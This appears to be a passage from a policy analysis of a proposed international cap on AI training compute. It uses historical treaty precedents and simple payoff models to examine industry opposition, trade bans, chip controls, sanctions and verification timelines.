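| Treatment of non-parties | Parties could build more if outsiders did | Weak at first; exporters tightened it over two decades | Trade restrictions | None in the 1972 convention | Chip export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of projects |
| Inspection | None | Instruments and visits at agreed points | Declarations and about 40 routine US inspections a year | Declarations and short visits | Continuous access to chips, and checks on research |

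The chemical treaty offers the most hope that AI companies will support a compute cap, but it is also the least similar case. Chemical companies gave up almost nothing they sold, whereas AI companies would have to give up their next model. In the earlier two-company example, a cap on both companies cuts each one's earnings before training costs by 56 per cent, from 72 to 32. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the loss is far larger than anything the chemical industry faced.

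Trade restrictions therefore could not change AI companies' minds as easily as they helped to change the chemical industry's. In the same example, suppose a rival's country adopts the cap and closes its market to the company's AI until the company's own government joins. If its government stays out, the company loses half its customers but still earns 64 at home from its new model. If its government joins, the company earns 32 from both markets together. The company would rather its government stayed out, unless training the new model costs more than 32.

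The cruiser limits come closest to a compute cap in what they would have taken from companies. As expected from MIRI's argument, the shipbuilders secretly paid for a campaign against a limit. But their only domestic customer for warships was the government, which wanted to spend less. Fanning considers saving money a principal reason for the Washington conference of 1921–22, since navies took a large share of national budgets. Finance ministers therefore had reason to support naval disarmament. A cap on AI, by contrast, would save governments little and might reduce tax revenue and economic growth.

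DuPont's change of position suggests that a company's view of a treaty depends heavily on what it sells. It opposed arms control when it sold military powder and supported the chemical treaty when it had no banned weapons to sell. Similarly, it accepted the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals once it expected to sell substitutes. Its first two positions were seventy years apart, so other changes may explain part of the difference. The drug companies' positions, taken at about the same time, show the effect of inspections. They supported a treaty whose inspections they could accept and resisted another whose inspections threatened their secrets. A compute cap would give AI companies both reasons to object.

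The fear of inspectors may be easier to overcome, because an inspector who only needs to know how much computation a chip has performed does not have to read an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole the weights could copy the whole product, much as a competitor could grow a stolen microbe. MIRI wants the coalition to develop tamper-resistant devices in the chips so that it needs fewer inspections. The Karlsruhe idea of measuring at a few agreed points worked in the same way for nuclear material, but the coalition would have to develop the AI version before companies could rely on it. Checking a ban on research is harder, because inspectors may be looking for an idea in somebody's head.

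A right to respond to outsiders would also work less well than it did for navies. Finke considers a treaty that parties could leave after four months' notice if a non-party was about to catch up. (The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months.) A navy could restore the balance by matching a rival's ten new cruisers, but if a rival is close to an uncontrollable superintelligence, racing to build another one does not make anybody safer. An escape clause might still persuade nervous companies and senators to accept a treaty, but using it would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

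AI companies would have a further reason to keep lobbying after a treaty took effect. Under most proposals, the limits would loosen once AI is safer, whereas nobody expects nerve gas to become safe. Finke reviewed eight sets of earlier agreements, including the Washington naval treaty, and found that none sets conditions for ending the agreement entirely once it has served its purpose. For AI, he proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. He expects companies to work hard to meet any such conditions, whether or not they have dealt with the underlying risk, and warns that with an expiry date, lobbyists would know when to concentrate their efforts.

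### What nuclear history suggests

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than experts once expected. In 1963, Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union, Cold War rivals, wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Vietnam War. Ryan argues that the treaty and its inspectors worked partly because governments designed them for rivals as well as friends. He criticises Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies for leaving out countries where dangerous work might take place.

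The West German dispute supports this optimistic reading, since governments overcame an industry's objections by making inspections less intrusive and accepting them at home. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would fear it about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, they would probably accept more intrusion than they would today. But nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated the treaty, and no comparable event has demonstrated the dangers of AI.

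Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and that governments should not try to control it the same way. Their objection is weaker against a cap on the largest training runs than against controls on AI in general, since only a few companies can afford such runs. But it does expose a weakness in the bargain. The nuclear treaty could offer countries reactors in return for giving up bombs, whereas MIRI's draft could offer access to existing AI but not to the more capable models that countries and companies want most, because it forbids them.

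The small number of nuclear powers may also make the treaty look more successful than it was, because many countries that could have built bombs had other reasons not to, such as American military protection. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since 1968. The world has survived these failures, partly because deterrence has so far helped to prevent the weapons' use, but a treaty against superintelligence might not survive even one failure.

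A global halt is more like an earlier nuclear plan than like the 1968 treaty. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The 1968 treaty placed the heaviest demands on countries that did not yet have the weapons, whereas MIRI's draft would place them on the two countries that are furthest ahead, though before either had built superintelligence.

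## Measures meant to make staying outside cost more than joining

A coalition can try to change the profits that lead companies to oppose an agreement. In the earlier two-company example, where the rules cost 1.5 per unit, a company earns 18 instead of 32 if only its country joins. Its rival outside the agreement earns 40.5, but would earn 24.5 if its own country joined too. Measures against non-parties therefore have to bring the bound company's profit back to about 32 and push the outsider's below 24.5.

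### Closing the market to outsiders

MIRI proposes that parties ban imports of AI services from non-party countries. In the example, the ban makes the bound company the only seller in its home market, where it earns about 27.6. It still earns 9 in the outsider's market, so its total profit rises from 18 to about 36.6. The outsider can sell only in its home market, so its profit falls from 40.5 to 20.25. The bound company is better off than with no treaty, and the outsider would gain if its country joined.

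Customers pay for this protection through a higher price, which rises from 4.5 to 6.75 above the original unit cost in the closed market. The value they get beyond what they pay falls by about half, from 28.1 to 13.8. The country as a whole still gains 4.2, but only because its company has taken profit from a foreign one.

The outsider's government can retaliate by closing its own market. The bound company then earns about 27.6, less than the 32 it earned without a treaty. The outsider earns 36, more than the 24.5 it would earn if its country joined. Both companies again oppose joining, and the country that imposed the ban is worse off than if it had not.

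Even a successful ban gives the company it protects a reason to lobby against letting the outsider's country join. That company would earn 36.6 while the border was closed, but only 24.5 once the country joined and the border reopened.

The ban hurts outsiders more when more of the world's customers live inside the coalition. With one company on each side, the outsider does better if its country joins once the coalition's share of customers passes these levels:

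| Rule | Outsider's country keeps its market open | Outsider's country retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1.5 per unit | 40% | 66% |
| Compute cap, before training costs | 75% | 80% |

The compute cap needs a much larger coalition because the outsider's better model earns so much wherever it can still be sold. With two equal markets, an import ban raises the capped company's profit from 8 to 40, still below the 72 it would earn if neither country joined. Training costs narrow that gap, and if the new model cost more than 32 to train and nobody retaliated, the ban alone would make both companies prefer joining.

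A milder treaty needs less protection. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large training runs unless government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. If a company expects the institutes to stop one new model in five, being bound alone would cost it 12.8 on average instead of 64, and an import ban would more than make up for that. But the treaty's main provisions include no rewards or penalties. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives separately, and consider trade and shared benefits more promising than a joint research programme.

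*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries instead of companies or models. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They would also ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country. Carmakers and drug companies in uncertified countries would then have a reason to lobby for joining, and they employ far more people than AI developers do. However, customs officers cannot tell which AI model a carmaker used to design a car.

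### The ozone treaty

The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), originally required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to ban imports of listed products containing them. Parties have since extended the import ban to more groups of chemicals, as UNEP's current text shows.

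The treaty let parties allow imports from a non-party if their meeting found that the country was complying fully and had supplied the data to prove it. The text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), includes this exemption. It also lets developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed limits on them in the early 1980s but backed international limits in 1986. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while most of Europe had not, and DuPont feared that new rules would again restrict only American companies. It also expected to sell substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. DuPont changed its position before governments agreed on the trade ban, so the ban cannot be the main explanation for the change.

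The ban probably mattered more to countries that were still deciding whether to join. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that it helped make the treaty self-enforcing. Once most buyers had joined, a producer outside the treaty had few customers left. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But a fund created in 1990 also paid developing countries' extra costs, and the substitutes turned out to be cheap, so it is hard to say how many would have stayed out without the ban.

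An AI coalition could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but not the conditions that helped the ban work. One was that companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell. No company has a safe AI model to sell that is as useful as the one an agreement would forbid.

### Climate clubs

Trade penalties might also hold together a treaty that costs its members more. Like Barrett in 1994, Nordhaus (2015) finds in *Climate Clubs* that stable coalitions achieve little without penalties. He then adds a uniform tariff on all members' imports from non-members. By contrast, the United States could abandon the Paris Agreement without any penalty, as Pomerleau (2020) notes in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*.

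Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10 per cent with required carbon prices of $12.50 to $100 a ton. At about $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough. In the import-ban calculation, too, a penalty strong enough to sustain a moderate rule can be too weak for a strict one.

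Members gain slightly from a small tariff because it lowers the price foreign sellers receive, so their threat to impose it is believable. But Nordhaus assumes outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

A club can also require less of most of its members. In the model of Iverson (2024), countries in a second tier must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. The United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without cooperation, though only a third of the efficient amount. An AI treaty could similarly impose heavy inspections on countries with frontier developers and require the rest only to refuse large training runs. Most countries would lose little by agreeing. But partial success may be worth less for AI than for climate,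 because a treaty that restrains only a third of the capable developers may not prevent any catastrophe, while a third of the efficient emissions cut still does some good.

### Trade law and free downloads

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally promise not to treat one member's products worse than another's. A trade ban aimed at non-parties would treat their products worse than those of parties. Treaty-makers have used such bans before, and *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* includes a proposal for one on plastics.

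A dispute over online gambling suggests what might happen to a ban on AI services. Antigua complained that the United States was blocking its gambling websites. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a country may restrict a service to protect public morals, but ruled against the United States because its laws appeared to let domestic companies take some remote bets on horse races. The United States did not open its market, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year.

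An AI coalition could better defend its ban under trade law if it imposed the same limits on its own companies and exempted any outsider that complied, as the Montreal Protocol does. It could also argue that its security required the ban. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so trade law would probably not stop a determined coalition, but it could still give outsiders a respectable reason to retaliate.

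Open-weight models are harder to keep out. If the outsider published the weights of a model as good as the bound company's, any data centre in the coalition could offer it at cost. The bound company could not match that price because it has an extra 1.5 per unit to recover, so it would lose the profit the import ban was meant to protect. The ban would still hurt the outsider, which would earn nothing directly from those copies, but it might publish anyway to weaken its rivals.

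The draft by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep using weights that developers have already released. The coalition would have to forbid its own data centres to run new models developed outside it. Inspectors would already be in every large facility, but mainly to distinguish training from ordinary use. Finding out which model each customer was running would be more intrusive, and inspectors still couldn't check people with small clusters.

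### Chips as penalty and reward

Denying chips to outsiders targets the source of their advantage. In the example with the smaller rule, suppose that scarce or outdated chips raise the outsider's cost per unit. If the increase is 1.5, the outsider does no better outside the treaty than inside it. If the increase is 3, the outsider earns 12.5 and the bound company earns 32 again. Under a compute cap, an outsider without enough chips to train the next model would have to sell its old one, like everyone else, and would earn 32 whether or not its country joined.

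The AI chip supply chain is concentrated enough to make such a policy plausible. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced ones. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

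Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, but would normally approve chip sales to one another. Even a party would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment, because it might otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

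The matching reward is access to the coalition's computing clusters. MIRI would let members use them for socially beneficial work, and wealthier parties would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. In the example, a company whose costs are 3 higher outside would nearly double its profit by joining, from 12.5 to 24.5. A company that already has all the chips it needs would gain nothing. The reward is also worth less if outsiders can get computing power another way. Scher and colleagues would at first let non-parties rent monitored chips inside the coalition over the internet, though they say the coalition could ban this too.

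A country could collect its chips and then leave the coalition. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what an AI chip had been doing or enforce limits on it, which would give the coalition some control over chips it had already delivered. If rival blocs did not trust a common design, each could supply its own processor. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the extra cost of a chip from 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

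How well denying chips to outsiders works depends on how much computing power they need. Belfield assumes frontier training will keep requiring enormous data centres, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training methods changed that. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that chip controls may already be unable to enforce it. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the cap, so 10,000 would take a little over a day. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about four months. Chip controls could therefore keep many outsiders well behind the frontier but still fail to keep them below the cap.

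China already faces a version of this policy, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. In late 2025, MIRI judged that China was trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain but making slow progress. Scher and colleagues note that China already produces some notable AI chips.

The restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from undercutting American ones. Finke puts the American lead in AI models at around seven months, which is longer than Raschka's estimate but still short. Denying chips would be much more effective against a country with no chip industry of its own.

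### When the United States or China stays out

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth. If output is a fair guide to the number of AI customers, a coalition of every country except China could pass every threshold in the import-ban table, but a coalition of every country except the United States would be large enough only for the smaller rule, not for the cap. Actual coalitions would be smaller than these, since many countries would refuse to take sides.

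Chips give a coalition less leverage over the United States than the location of the factories suggests. TSMC and ASML are based abroad, but Nvidia designs its chips in California, and ASML's San Diego site makes the light source for its most advanced machines. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection.

China could retaliate by withholding materials. In April 2025, it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals in response to American tariffs, and within weeks some foreign car factories had stopped production because they could not get magnets.

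Treaties also tend to make exceptions for important outsiders. The Basel Convention generally bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties. The United States never ratified it, but still trades such waste with many parties under separate agreements that the convention allows. An AI coalition would face similar pressure to grant exceptions, and one exception for a frontier developer could defeat the coalition's purpose. Trade and chip measures could help the United States and China bring in other countries, but neither could rely on such measures to force the other to join.

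### Taking effect only when enough countries have joined

When a treaty takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, no country has to go first. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

Under such a clause, the company whose country ratifies first keeps earning 32 until the other country ratifies, so its earnings never fall to 18. The rival gains less from refusing, because the treaty doesn't take effect without its country and it earns 32 instead of 40.5. That is still more than the 24.5 it would earn under the treaty, but the gain from refusing shrinks from 16 to 7.5.

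If training is expensive, the clause may be enough by itself. In the earlier example, where a forbidden model costs 50 to train, each company earns 22 if both race and 32 if both obey the cap. Neither can gain by keeping its country out if that stops the treaty from taking effect, so both would want their governments to ratify. If training cost only 20, both would prefer to race, and the clause would only protect each from being bound alone.

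The danger is that a few countries can then block everyone else. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years later several, including the United States and China, still have not. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of rich countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, Russia's ratification became essential. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

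The MIRI draft has no article on entry into force, although its council could not work as designed without both the United States and China. Formally requiring both to ratify before the treaty takes effect would reassure their companies without giving smaller countries a veto. But companies could go on training stronger models until both had ratified.

### Bans on helping outside projects

An outsider needs people, money and ideas as well as chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues bars parties from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying controlled tools for it. They give the example of a company in one country that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI would extend the threat of arrest to researchers who move to a non-party state. It would also fund safer jobs for former AI developers, which would make those developers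 more expensive for outsiders to hire.

In the two-company example, these rules would raise the outsider's training cost. A company shut out of the coalition's market earns 64 at home from its new model, before subtracting the cost of training it, compared with 32 if its country joins. The company does better outside if training costs 20, which leaves it with 44, but worse if the loss of foreign staff and investors raises the cost to 35, which leaves it with 29.

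Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. They also quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. Losing access to such a small group could seriously delay anyone outside the agreement. There is a precedent for paying people to avoid dangerous work. An international centre founded in 1994 funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists.

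The ban would have much less effect on a country with many researchers of its own. AI systems that can do research would weaken it further, because a country outside the agreement could run more copies of them instead of recruiting people. A ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

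### From sanctions to disabled hardware

If other measures fail, the draft allows parties to stop a project directly. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware with military force. The party would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

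This threat could change a company's decision even if the coalition was unlikely to carry it out. The outsider that earns 64 at home from a model costing 20 to train keeps 44, compared with 32 if its country joins. If it thought there was a 19 per cent chance that the coalition would destroy its data centres before it earned anything, it would expect to keep slightly less than 32 by staying outside. Unlike liability, this penalty would come before any catastrophe.

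The outsider's government also has to believe the threat, and it has reasons from past cases to doubt it. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would risk war over a danger that the state's government might not believe is real. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

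Threats of attack can also lead a government to hide its project or rush to finish it. MIRI warns that parties may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not sure they can stop such a project.

### How long the coalition has to respond

Penalties work only if the coalition has time to use them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two rivals, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of its progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source would run out as the gap closed.

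Each country receives 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time receives 3.2, while the country that waits receives 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, the leader restarts and both race, so each receives 1. Complying therefore gives a certain gain of 1.5 over racing, while cheating gives a gain of 2.2 only if it isn't caught in time. The two are equally attractive when the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent.

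A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's figures, the countries can afford enough monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond.

That time shrinks even when everyone obeys, because companies keep installing chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Cooperation can last until month 18.9, and other assumptions move that date:

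| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

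These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of how governments value them. The leader's threat to restart may also not be credible. If a race carried the 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after discovering the cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

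The model also allows a rough comparison of measures against an outsider. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, extends its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which ideas reach it extends that time to 14.9 months. Better security and bans on help may therefore delay the follower more than chip controls would, at least while it depends so heavily on the leader's ideas. The MIRI draft could also delay catch-up directly, because it lets the coalition limit total AI chip production.

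Finke proposes that parties give four months' notice before withdrawing, based on how quickly an outsider could catch up. He imagines a non-party that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once would be free to resume training when the outsider was ready. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The reasoning assumes that parties cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's build-up.

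A short notice period limits what a company can lose to undercutting. If the profits in the example are yearly, a cap that binds a company alone costs it 64 a year, or about 21 over four months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must first give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. These terms remove most of the reward for leaving, but they also give a company worried about being undercut a strong reason to oppose joining.

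In Gan's example, if the leader had to wait even four months before restarting, cooperation could hold for only about the first four months of the pause. A 12-month delay would make cooperation impossible from the start. The treaty could let parties restart immediately after a proven violation and keep the longer notice for other withdrawals. Under the MIRI draft, however, the council can find a violation only if the United States and China both agree, so either could block a finding against itself.
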